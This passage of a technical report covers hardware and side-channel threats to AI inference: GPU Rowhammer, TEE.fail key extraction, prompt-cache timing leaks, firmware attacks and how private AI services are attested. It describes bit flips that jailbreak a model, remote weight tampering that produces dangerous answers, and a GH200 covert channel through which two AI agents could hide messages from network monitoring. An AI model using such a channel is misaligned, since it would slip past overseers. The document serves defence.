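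With ECC disabled, the four cards together produced 387 double flips and two triple flips. Lin and colleagues could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider did not let them change the setting. Across four banks, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected, leaving a wrong value.

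A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour on their A6000. If each reset takes about 20 minutes, the card is unavailable for nearly a quarter of the time. Within 18 hours, the card had also marked itself as eligible for replacement.

Detecting errors didn't prevent a takeover either, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one. That was long enough to gain root access to a host whose IOMMU was off. The silent error gave root access even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. These results come from one card and a single silent error, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed elsewhere, though an attacker who can keep trying needs only one such error.

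NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. It now recommends using ECC together with IOMMU isolation and says ECC alone is not a complete defence, according to a notice from OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computing for researchers. NVIDIA also says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. Two of the Toronto attacks succeeded with an IOMMU on, so it is safer to assume that it limits the attack rather than blocks it.

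Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which would reveal a careless attacker. But the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections, and the log of replaced memory rows doesn't include silent errors. According to The Next Web, the researchers recommend against letting tenants who don't trust one another share a physical GPU. The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, so cloud companies should no longer assume that the attack requires a specialist team.

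### What is known about data-centre memory

All the GPUs with confirmed bit flips use GDDR6 memory. The large data-centre chips that train and run frontier models instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of memory inside the processor's package.

The results for HBM are reassuring but limited. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor produced none on an A30 with HBM2. These chips may resist Rowhammer, or the attack patterns, which the researchers developed for GDDR6, may just not suit them. GPUThor also failed on newer GDDR6 cards, and Lin and colleagues suspect that differences in Target Row Refresh are the reason.

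HBM is not inherently immune to Rowhammer. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) characterised the vulnerability of six HBM2 chips. The tests used programmable circuit boards, which gave much closer control over the memory than a GPU program has. An attack on a data-centre GPU would have to achieve a similar effect despite the GPU's caches and defences.

Neither GPU study tested HBM3 or HBM3e, the memory used in Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips. Both have additional error correction inside the memory chips, which TechSpot says switches on automatically. Lin and colleagues point out that researchers have caused multiple bit flips in DDR5, the memory used in current servers, despite similar protection. The A100 and later server chips can also confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which prevents one tenant from crashing the others, but they would not confine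 an undetected error.

Rowhammer has been demonstrated on the A6000, so a hospital that runs a small model on a shared A6000 should move to a card of its own. Labs that rent B300s do not currently face a demonstrated Rowhammer attack.

### Weights that change after the check

Rowhammer also makes it less certain that a running model is the one a developer tested. The virtual machine records a hash of the weights as they load, and that hash doesn't change if someone later flips a bit in GPU memory.

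A skilled attacker could do more harm by jailbreaking a model than by ruining its accuracy, which users would soon notice. Coalson and colleagues report in *PrisonBreak* (2025), which Lin and colleagues cite, that 25 or fewer well-chosen bit flips can make a language model answer requests it should refuse. The altered model might otherwise behave normally. Choosing the bits requires knowledge of the weights, so openly published models are more exposed than secret ones.

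An operator could periodically rehash the weights in GPU memory or reload them from a verified copy, but neither measure would be enough against GPUBreach. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues left the weights unchanged and altered a single branch in NVIDIA's mathematical software on the GPU, which reduced the accuracy of several models from as much as 80% to zero. A useful check therefore has to cover the programs as well as the weights. Regularly testing the model with prompts that have known correct responses, including some it should refuse, would catch some changes that a hash of the weights misses.

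### Signals between hardware partitions

MIG separates the main parts of a GPU, but some smaller circuits still serve the whole chip. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found one such circuit in NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a 72-core CPU to a Hopper GPU.

The GPU in a GH200 can work directly on data in the CPU's memory. Hardware counters track how often it accesses each block of that data, and after 256 accesses the driver moves the block into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. There are only 256 counters, and all MIG partitions share them. When they run out, the GPU reassigns a counter from one block to another, and the first block's count is lost.

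This makes a covert channel possible, an unintended way for two cooperating programs on opposite sides of a boundary to communicate. The receiver accesses a block almost often enough to make it move. To send a 1, the sender uses enough other blocks to take over the receiver's counter, so the block stays where it is. To send a 0, the sender does nothing, and the block moves. The receiver tells which bit was sent by timing its next access.

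Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits per second this way, and 1.5% of them were wrong. Using two sets of counters raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second, with about 5% wrong. How useful the slower, more accurate version is depends on the size of the secret.

| What the sender passes on | Time at 8,500 bits per second |
|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 0.03 seconds |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 3 seconds |
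| The 115-gigabyte model from the earlier example | 3.4 years |
| A terabyte of weights | 30 years |

Nobody will steal a frontier model's weights through this channel, but a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from a disk could use it to steal the 256-bit key that decrypts them. About four of the bits would arrive wrong on average, but sending the key a few times would correct the errors in a fraction of a second. The thief would need a program inside the lab's partition that can read the key, such as a compromised software library. Two AI agents in separate partitions could also use the channel to exchange messages that network monitoring wouldn't detect.

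A second leak doesn't need a cooperating program. All the containers on a GH200 share one driver, which moves a spy's data more slowly when busy with another tenant. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to identify which of 20 language models the other tenant was running, with about 94% accuracy. When they trained the method on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy was 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing.

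They also estimated the combined length of a prompt and its answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used only 20 prompts and a one-billion-parameter model that handled one request at a time. Many requests overlap on a busy server, which should make the estimate much less accurate. The length of a conversation also reveals far less than its content.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need tenants to share it. Calling the leak coarse is fair for the spying experiments, which recovered neither prompts nor weights. It is much less convincing for the covert channel, because even a coarse channel could carry something as short as a key.

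The researchers propose dividing the counters among the partitions and isolating each tenant's use of the driver. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software can give each tenant its own driver, but it doesn't support Arm-based systems such as the GH200. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also caution that similar delays might appear in the host software that manages the virtual GPUs. Other researchers had already found that MIG partitions share a cache for address translations. For now, a lab that needs to keep keys away from other tenants should rent the whole GH200.

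### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Renting whole GPUs doesn't separate the lab's own customers from one another. The hospital's prompts may run on the same copy of the model as prompts from hundreds of other users, and the serving software often reuses computations from one user's prompt when processing another's.

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. The server can process that text once, keep the resulting part of the KV cache, and reuse it for the next prompt that starts the same way. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the time saved for a seven-billion-parameter model running in vLLM on an A100. With the beginning cached, the first token of the answer arrived in 22% of the usual time.

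A difference that large is easy to detect over the internet. An attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess, and time the response. A fast response suggests that the server has recently processed the same words. The attacker can then extend the guess piece by piece. If the hospital uses a standard form, for example, the attacker may only need to guess the patient's details. Addagada reports that three published attacks of this kind had success rates of up to 100% against unprotected vLLM and SGLang servers, though the rates varied with the cache and the structure of the prompts.

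Encryption doesn't help, because the attacker never reads the hospital's data. Confidential mode and attestation don't help either if the lab's approved software shares the cache.

According to *Mirage* (2026), the most direct defence is to stop reusing cached work between tenants. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that each user can still reuse their own earlier prompts, which covers long conversations and repeated instructions, so the server loses only the savings from sharing between users. The paper also proposes SafeKV, a system that aims to recover some of those savings by detecting private text and sharing the rest. The detector can make mistakes, so SafeKV adds a second safeguard that acts while the server is running.

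Addagada's solution adds a secret value for each customer, called a salt, to the labels the server uses to find cached work, so one customer's prompt can't match another's. The server doesn't have to recognise private text. Salting the whole prompt would end all sharing, so Addagada adds the salt only from the point where prompts begin to differ, which lets customers keep sharing common instructions. In a simulation based on the A100 measurements, this retained an estimated 93% of the cache's benefit. But the server has to place the boundary correctly, because the leak returns if it treats part of a patient's record as common text.

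A separate cache is safer for the hospital, which should ask the lab to confirm that the serving software has one. The lab can still share a cache among customers who send nothing confidential.

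## Defending against people who can touch the hardware

Someone who opens a server can reach parts that its tenants cannot. The most exposed are the memory modules, small circuit boards in slots beside the CPU, where a confidential virtual machine keeps its data. The CPU encrypts this data before sending it over the wires to the modules. Earlier researchers estimated that equipment for tapping those wires would cost about $170,000, which made the risk look remote. In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

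### How repeated ciphertext gives away a key

Intel's server CPUs encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS. In simplified form, a block of data P at a given address becomes

C = E(P ⊕ t) ⊕ t

Here E is encryption under a secret key, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and t is a value that the processor computes from the address. The same data gives different ciphertexts at different addresses, but writing it to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext because nothing in the formula changes over time.

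Suppose the hospital's software always stores a test result at one address, as either "positive" or "negative". Someone watching the wires sees only two ciphertexts there. Once they learn which is which, perhaps by sending in a sample of their own, they can read every later result without breaking the encryption, until the virtual machine restarts with a new key.

Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to steal a key used to certify an Intel machine's attestation reports. To sign a message with the key, software picks a fresh secret number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the software splits k into chunks of a few bits and looks up each chunk's result in a precomputed table. With four-bit chunks, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and a 256-bit k would take 64 lookups. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts that the table's entries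 produce, then matched the ciphertext from each lookup to an entry, which revealed k one chunk at a time.

A single signature was enough. It contains two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

where h is the hash of the message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Once k is known, d is the only unknown left, and the attacker can solve for it:

d = (sk − h)r⁻¹ mod n

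The attack also requires control of the host's software. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, and the cheap equipment could monitor only one of their 16 channels. Chuang and colleagues therefore worked out which addresses belong to which module, changed the host's operating system to place the target data on the monitored one, and emptied the processor's caches to force the data across the wires. An intruder would find this difficult, but a dishonest cloud operator already controls the host.

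Two related attacks came out a few weeks earlier. WireTap used the same kind of dictionary against Intel's SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM defeated protections on both Intel and AMD servers by redirecting memory addresses with a circuit board costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the paper's authors work.

### What an attacker can do with one stolen key

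Chuang and colleagues attacked Intel machines that were fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. With a key from one of them, the researchers could run any software on an unprotected machine and sign a false report that it was running under TDX.

In an attack on dstack, the software that Phala's confidential cloud uses, the researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside any TEE. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. This worked because they had broken the CPU's half of the evidence and nothing tied the GPU's half to the same server. They did not extract a key from a GPU or read its memory, so an article quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) overstates the result for NVIDIA when it describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chip makers.

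The lab's key broker would be vulnerable to the same trick. A cloud administrator could buy one Intel server, extract its key at home, and ask the broker for the key to the weights. The administrator would forge a CPU report containing the measurements the lab expects and the administrator's own public key. The GPU report could come from a real GPU elsewhere. The broker would send the weight key, and the administrator could decrypt the copy of the weights on the cloud company's disk. Nobody would have touched the server that was supposed to run the model, so guards around it would not have helped.

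AMD keeps its attestation keys out of main memory, which makes this route harder. Its newest server chips also hide ciphertext from the hypervisor. But someone tapping the wires can still see the ciphertext, and Chuang and colleagues extracted ordinary signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker can use software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation launched in 2021. The attack first runs unauthorised code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts firmware. It then exploits weak access controls on the chip's fuses to read the secret. AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from this secret, so anyone who has it can impersonate a fully patched machine.

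### The makers' exclusion of physical attacks

Intel and AMD both say that these attacks fall outside what they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice keeps its earlier exclusion of them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because the attacks are out of scope. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel adds that it had stated the limits of AES-XTS in 2021.

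Intel's publications are inconsistent about this. Kodalapura, writing for the company, lists protection from simple physical attacks, including memory probing and swapping memory modules, among TDX's objectives. Perhaps "simple" refers to stealing a module and reading it elsewhere, which encryption prevents. But a customer could easily think this includes attacks with a $1,000 probe.

No patch is available, because the encryption circuits are part of the silicon. Intel says new microcode cannot change them, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel's SGX for personal computers varied the ciphertext with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and the server design had to cover a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

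Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on who has the machine.

In a lab's own guarded data centre, it is reasonable to assume that attackers can't touch the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a working server and collect the results, probably with help from several people who might talk. However, the post says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. A lab preparing for the state attackers of SL5 therefore has to consider that any technician who opens a server could expose its keys.

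The exclusion matters much more when the party being checked owns the chip. Suppose a government promises that its accelerators are not training a model beyond an agreed size, and offers signed reports as proof. It controls the host and the building, can practise on spare servers for months, and can afford to destroy a few. With one stolen CPU key, it could sign false reports that show compliance and fake any location check that relied on that key. Inspectors could still learn something from the GPU's report, since nobody has shown that TEE.fail can forge one, but that report does not cover the driver or the model.

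Blockchain networks have already faced this problem, because many let strangers join by presenting a valid attestation report. The Ritual employee found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

Having more than one company run the same calculation can help a regulator check the result. If one of three companies cheats, its result will differ from the other two, provided that the calculation is repeatable. But each company that holds the weights is another place from which someone can steal them, so this arrangement is worse for a lab that wants to keep its weights secret.

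### Vendor changes in 2026

The main change is that Intel now offers Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let a server's owner vouch for it. The owner reads a unique identifier from Intel's certificate for the machine and signs a statement containing it. The lab's key broker then compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from another server is tied to that server's identifier, so a report forged with it would not match the owner's statement. The tools for this were still missing when the Ritual employee wrote, but Sakurai reports that Intel had added them to its attestation software by September.

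| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD, through a key that AMD derives for it | AMD | Apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | Any owner | Intel | Tied to Intel's own identifiers |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype, tested on Arm only in emulation |
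| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, after people witness the hardware | Depends on the registry | Slow, because someone has to check each CPU |

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own proposal, adds about five milliseconds to each check, so the delay is no reason to skip this step. However, the check is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs. The cloud company's signature is useful if the lab trusts the company's guards, but it is of little use in the government example, where the owner is the party under suspicion. In that case, inspectors would have to keep the list of machines themselves.

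Intel also offers a stronger memory mode (Intel, 2026). The processor attaches a tag of about 28 bits to each 64-byte line of memory and checks it whenever it reads the line back. A random change to a line would pass the check about once in 268 million tries. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, which change where data goes. But identical data can still produce identical ciphertext, so the tags do not stop an attacker who only observes the ciphertext. The tags also take up space that the server would otherwise use for error correction, which makes the memory less reliable.

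### Sealing a card and sealing a rack

Engineers solved much of this problem for small devices decades ago. The IBM 4758, introduced in 1997, was a card that banks and others plugged into a server to hold their most valuable keys. It had its own processor, memory and encryption circuits, all wrapped in a mesh of fine conductive lines and set in resin. Drilling through the mesh would break or short a line. A battery-powered circuit would detect this, even when the server was off, and immediately erase the keys.

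This is called tamper response. It protects a secret better than tamper evidence, such as a seal that shows a break-in afterwards, because the card erases the secret before the intruder can reach it. The 4758 also reacted to abnormal temperatures, voltages and radiation. Cold was a particular concern because chilled memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power, so an attacker might freeze the card before cutting the circuit.

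FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys, has four levels of protection. Level 1 has no special requirements for the casing, and Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible signs. A Level 3 device has to erase its keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects intrusion from any direction and protection against unusual temperatures and voltages. In 1998, IBM's 4758 coprocessor became the first device to reach Level 4.

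TEE.fail could not have been connected to a 4758, because the wires between processor and memory were inside the mesh. But the seal did not protect against flawed software. In 2001 Michael Bond and Richard Clayton, at the University of Cambridge, extracted keys from a 4758 without opening it, by sending permitted commands in an order that IBM's banking software failed to guard against. A sealed AI server would have the same weakness if an attacker could get its serving software to release the weights.

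It would also be much harder to build. A card like the 4758 could draw at most 25 watts, and the heat escaped through its case. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, and a mesh around it would need many openings for coolant pipes and thick power and network cables. A bank would replace a broken card whole, but technicians have to replace fans, cables, memory modules and GPUs in a rack throughout its life, and each repair would break the seal.

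False alarms are also more disruptive. If each sealed rack raised one every ten years, a data centre with 1,000 racks would have one about every four days. Each would stop 72 GPUs until someone inspected the rack and restored its keys. During a training run, one stopped rack may hold up all the others.

A lab can still seal the small parts. It could keep its master keys in a modern descendant of the 4758 and release them to the racks only as needed. It could also fit each rack with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door. The weights in GPU memory would soon fade, and the key broker could withhold the key until two people had inspected the inside. The rack would still be less secure than a Level 4 card, because an intruder with enough time could cut through the side panel or disable the switch. The lab would need guards and cameras to protect against both.

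### Compromised firmware and suppliers

An attacker can sometimes get the same access remotely, through the small computers inside the server. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators restart, monitor and update a server remotely, even when the server is switched off. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, which handle networking and storage tasks for the data centre. Reinstalling the server's main operating system does not replace the firmware on either device.

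Flaws in these parts are common. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers report finding 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and writing working exploits for nine of them. They warn that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet.

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated what someone with such access could do to a model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. It is a vendor's report, since Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and hardware, and NVIDIA sells the tested platform and security tools for it.

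Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* carries CNN's account of the results. The researchers changed a model's weights remotely, which greatly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the compromised hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

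The attacker generally needed to be on a network that could reach the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings had to be off. From the DPU, the attacker could read and change the server's memory directly. An NVIDIA spokesperson called the scenarios hypothetical and told CNN that strong memory access protections can block this access. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt them, but considered the attack fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access.

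That judgement seems right, and it is mildly reassuring. The examples show that the attack is possible on a badly configured server, but they don't show how common such servers are. Confidential mode, which keeps plaintext away from other devices in the server, should also block the version that CNN describes. On an ordinary server, a hash of the weights taken at loading would miss the change, just as it misses a Rowhammer bit flip.

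Confidential virtual machines also have a firmware problem. When one boots, the host supplies configuration tables that can contain small programs. The virtual machine's kernel runs these programs with access to all of the virtual machine's memory. In an attack called BadAML, a malicious host uses such programs to read or change private data. The Ritual employee writes that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server, and that Google Cloud published no signed reference values for its tables. Without such values, a customer cannot tell a harmless table from a malicious one.

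Google publishes the boot firmware for these machines and signs the firmware's measurements. But according to the same post, it does not publish the source code, so customers can't rebuild the firmware to check it. The same is true of much of NVIDIA's firmware.

### Keys and secrets lost before delivery

A server passes through factories, warehouses and lorries before it reaches the lab. Anyone who holds it for a day could use TEE.fail to extract its key, remove the attack equipment and send it on. The lab would then add the server to its list of trusted machines, so reports forged with the stolen key would carry an approved identifier.

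Sakurai proposes that the new owner reset the platform when it arrives. On Intel servers, a factory reset also generates a new identifier for ownership endorsements, so endorsements of the old one no longer apply. TEE Anchor uses a different identifier, and Sakurai lists resettable identifiers as future work. Intel's scheme is therefore safer for servers that have had many owners.

Chip makers and their suppliers also hold secrets that could help an attacker. On 3 December 2026 the ransom group INC Ransom claimed to have stolen 650 gigabytes of NVIDIA's data, including firmware and debugging material for BMCs, but this is unconfirmed. Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* reports that the group's screenshots mention Ingrasys, a supplier of NVIDIA. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) notes that NVIDIA found no indication of a breach when another group made a similar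 claim in November, and that the files may be the same ones. If the files are genuine, they could help people search for flaws in the firmware. Stolen NVIDIA signing keys would be far more dangerous, but the group's list of stolen material does not mention any.

### Open designs for roots of trust

A customer who can inspect a root of trust does not have to rely entirely on its maker's word. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open source, so anyone can search their designs for mistakes and backdoors. OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, is a block that chip makers can build into a CPU or GPU to measure its firmware.

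An open design does not prove that a particular chip follows it. A factory could add a hidden circuit, and the maker could still load closed firmware. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort that the Ritual employee describes, is working on both the manufacturing problem and physical attacks. One of its projects uses open silicon that people can inspect without destroying it. Another makes a signing key from tiny random variations in the chip, so the key is never stored and probing the chip tends to destroy the key. Developing the signing device alone is a four-year programme, so none of this will protect accelerators that a lab buys now.

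### A checklist of physical and supply-chain controls

The lab should start with the first control below because it is cheap and blocks the attack route that doesn't require access to the data centre.

| Control | What it would have stopped | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A key broker that accepts only listed CPUs and GPUs, and records which belong together | A report forged with a key from a server elsewhere; a GPU report from an unlisted card | Tampering with a listed server |
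| A platform reset on delivery, before the server joins the list | Use of an attestation key that someone extracted in transit | Equipment left inside the server |
| Two technicians at every opened server, with cameras and an inspection of the memory slots afterwards | Fitting the equipment for TEE.fail, WireTap or Battering RAM | Technicians who collude |
| Memory integrity mode on Intel servers that support it | Address redirection of the kind Battering RAM uses | TEE.fail and WireTap, which only listen |
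| Master keys in a sealed module with tamper response | Theft of those keys by opening the module | Flaws in the module's software, as in 2001 |
| BMCs and DPUs on a separate, restricted network, with current firmware and memory access protections on | The Eclypsium demonstration | An administrator with access to that network |
| Signed reference values for all firmware and boot tables, checked at every start | Modified firmware; BadAML | A backdoor that the maker itself signed |
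| Boot firmware that the customer can rebuild from source | A backdoor in the maker's build that is missing from the published source | Hidden circuits in the chip |
| Removal from the list when a server is sold or scrapped | A buyer who extracts its key and poses as the lab's data centre | Copies of the weights key released earlier |

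## Offering private AI services that can still be checked

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can't negotiate with the lab, read its serving code or keep their own list of approved servers, as a hospital can, so their phone has to check the service automatically before it sends the question. Three large companies have built services meant to keep prompts secret even from the operator. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, Meta described Private Processing for WhatsApp in June 2025, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025.

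### How a phone checks a server

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains the check in detail. Suppose a user asks WhatsApp to summarise a long group chat.

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, a token that proves it is running the real WhatsApp without revealing who owns it.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Meta chooses a server without seeing the address.
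3. The phone sends a nonce. Software inside the confidential virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, and the AMD processor signs a report tied to both the nonce and the new public key.
4. The phone checks the signature against a copy of AMD's root key in the app, and rejects firmware older than a set version.
5. The phone checks that a third company, Cloudflare, has signed the hashes of the software and models on the server, and that Meta has not revoked any of them.
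6. If everything passes, the phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the virtual machine hold.

The fifth step is necessary because a phone can't tell honest software from dishonest software by its hash. A public log records every version where researchers can look for it. If Meta built a version that copied messages, it would have to register that version's hash before any phone would connect, and the entry would remain as evidence. The log makes cheating much harder to hide, though it can't prevent it. The relay also helps, because Meta can't easily direct one journalist to a compromised server without knowing which request is the journalist's.

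Meta's log is a simple list that Cloudflare maintains, so WhatsApp users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Stronger logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that lets anyone verify that nobody has removed or altered an earlier entry.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple offers outsiders the most ways to check its private AI service. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish every production build of its server software and to let its devices send data only to servers running publicly listed software. Researchers can run that software in a virtual lab, and AppleInsider reports that Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

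Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June that the most demanding requests would go to NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which should expose a forged attestation report from a server outside it. Attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent makers wherever a compromised component could leak user data. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for the service so that outsiders can inspect that layer too. Apple planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

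Google's service depends much more on Google. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) summarises a review of the system by the security firm NCC Group, which took ten consultants 100 person-days. It explains that the phone trusts a public key whose matching private key is held in a Google key store. The key store decrypts data only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all the software in Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

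Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google itself could still expose their data, for example by having Borg Prime issue false tokens. They consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the TPUs that run the models. Their argument also applies to Apple's original service, since Apple makes the chips it runs on. When the chip maker and the operator are different companies, as with WhatsApp, faking an attestation report should require both companies' help.

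| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Every production build is public | Eligible researchers get the binaries; models and system prompts stay private | Hashes are public; auditors can examine binaries and source code |
| Record of versions | Tamper-evident public log | List signed by Cloudflare | Ledger published by Google |
| Who checks the server's attestation | The user's device | The user's phone | Google's internal systems |
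| Outside testing | Virtual lab and rewards; access to live research servers promised for the Google Cloud version | Audit before launch, rewards | Audit, with wider rewards planned |

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that experts will later be able to inspect the attestation evidence themselves. Google also says its hardened TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, offer protection comparable to a typical TEE. It describes this protection only for its own service, not for customers who rent TPUs.

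### What an audit found at WhatsApp

Publishing software is useful only if somebody examines it. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational.

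Several of the serious problems would have let an attacker read messages while attestation still passed. In one, the virtual machine loaded a settings file after the processor had measured the software. A malicious insider could have used the LD_PRELOAD setting, which tells Linux to load extra code into a program, to copy every message to another server without changing the measurement. Meta now rejects that setting and restricts the characters that settings may contain.

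The original design also had no nonce, so someone who broke into one virtual machine once could have saved its attestation report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and presented the old report to phones indefinitely. The phones also accepted whatever version number the firmware reported, so vulnerable old firmware could have passed as new. The servers running the models did not check NVIDIA's attestation. In Meta's current design, the virtual machine checks the GPU's report at start-up and shuts down if the check fails.

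None of these attacks required a flaw in the basic idea of a TEE. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes and recommends testing what happens when each component misbehaves. The audit is strong evidence that passing an attestation check does little to establish privacy until someone has looked for inputs the measurement leaves out.

The Trail of Bits audit rated the leak of user data through tokenization as only informational, which now looks too low. Hornetz and colleagues have since recovered whole prompts this way from Intel machines. AMD, whose processors Meta uses, also leaves it to software developers to prevent such leaks.

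Some data leaves the protected environment by design. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reported in May that Meta was extending Private Processing to conversations with its AI assistant. When a prompt requires current information, a model on Private Processing can send an unencrypted search query to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits these queries to 100 characters each and five per prompt, does not attach the user's identity, and lets users turn searching off. However, a 100-character query can still contain details that might identify the user, such as a rare disease and a small town.

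### Protecting the model as well as the user

The consumer services mainly protect users' data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, treats keeping users' data secret and keeping the model secret as separate goals, and a system can meet either or both. If the cloud company decrypts the hospital's prompts before passing them to the TEE, the hospital's data are exposed, even though the lab's weights may still be safe.

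Their design centres on a loader, a program inside the TEE that decrypts the weights and prompts, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. The loader contains no secrets of its own, so the lab, the cloud company and the user can all read its source code. They also need to confirm that the running program came from that code, and the best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each party can then build the loader and compare its hash with the one in the attestation report.

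Pattern Labs and Anthropic hope that one loader could serve many models and might rarely need to change, which would keep audits manageable, but Meta releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week to include the latest kernel updates. Trail of Bits rated the difficulty of reproducing those images as a serious problem.

The lab also has to decide where to keep the key to the weights.

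| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the cloud company's own key service | Easy to set up, with built-in support for attestation | Anyone who can edit the access policy can give themselves the key |
| On a machine the lab controls | The cloud company can't change the policy | The lab has to build a secure service and check attestation correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because many TEEs have no permanent storage |

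RAND effectively requires the third option for SL4 and SL5. For models this dangerous, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the lab's staff might have no direct access to the weights, from the start of training onwards.

Old versions of the loader are dangerous in any of these arrangements. An attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, pass attestation because the key service still accepts its hash, and use the flaw to steal the weights. The lab has to remove each retired version from the approved list to prevent this. Meta handles a similar risk by making its software expire after weeks or months.

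Since the guide appeared, companies have deployed the design's protections for user data much more visibly than its protections for model weights. Meta and Google run their own models on their own servers, so they have no outside host to hide the weights from. Apple now uses another company's data centres, but its announcement is about user data, and Google helped to build the models. Smaller developers can start from OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private AI services (InfoQ, 2025). None of these is a clear example of a frontier lab hiding its weights from the company that hosts them.

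### Who notices misuse

The operator of a private service can't search conversations for people seeking help with weapons or hacking. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that the attested software can do the monitoring, so society can have private AI and still prevent misuse.

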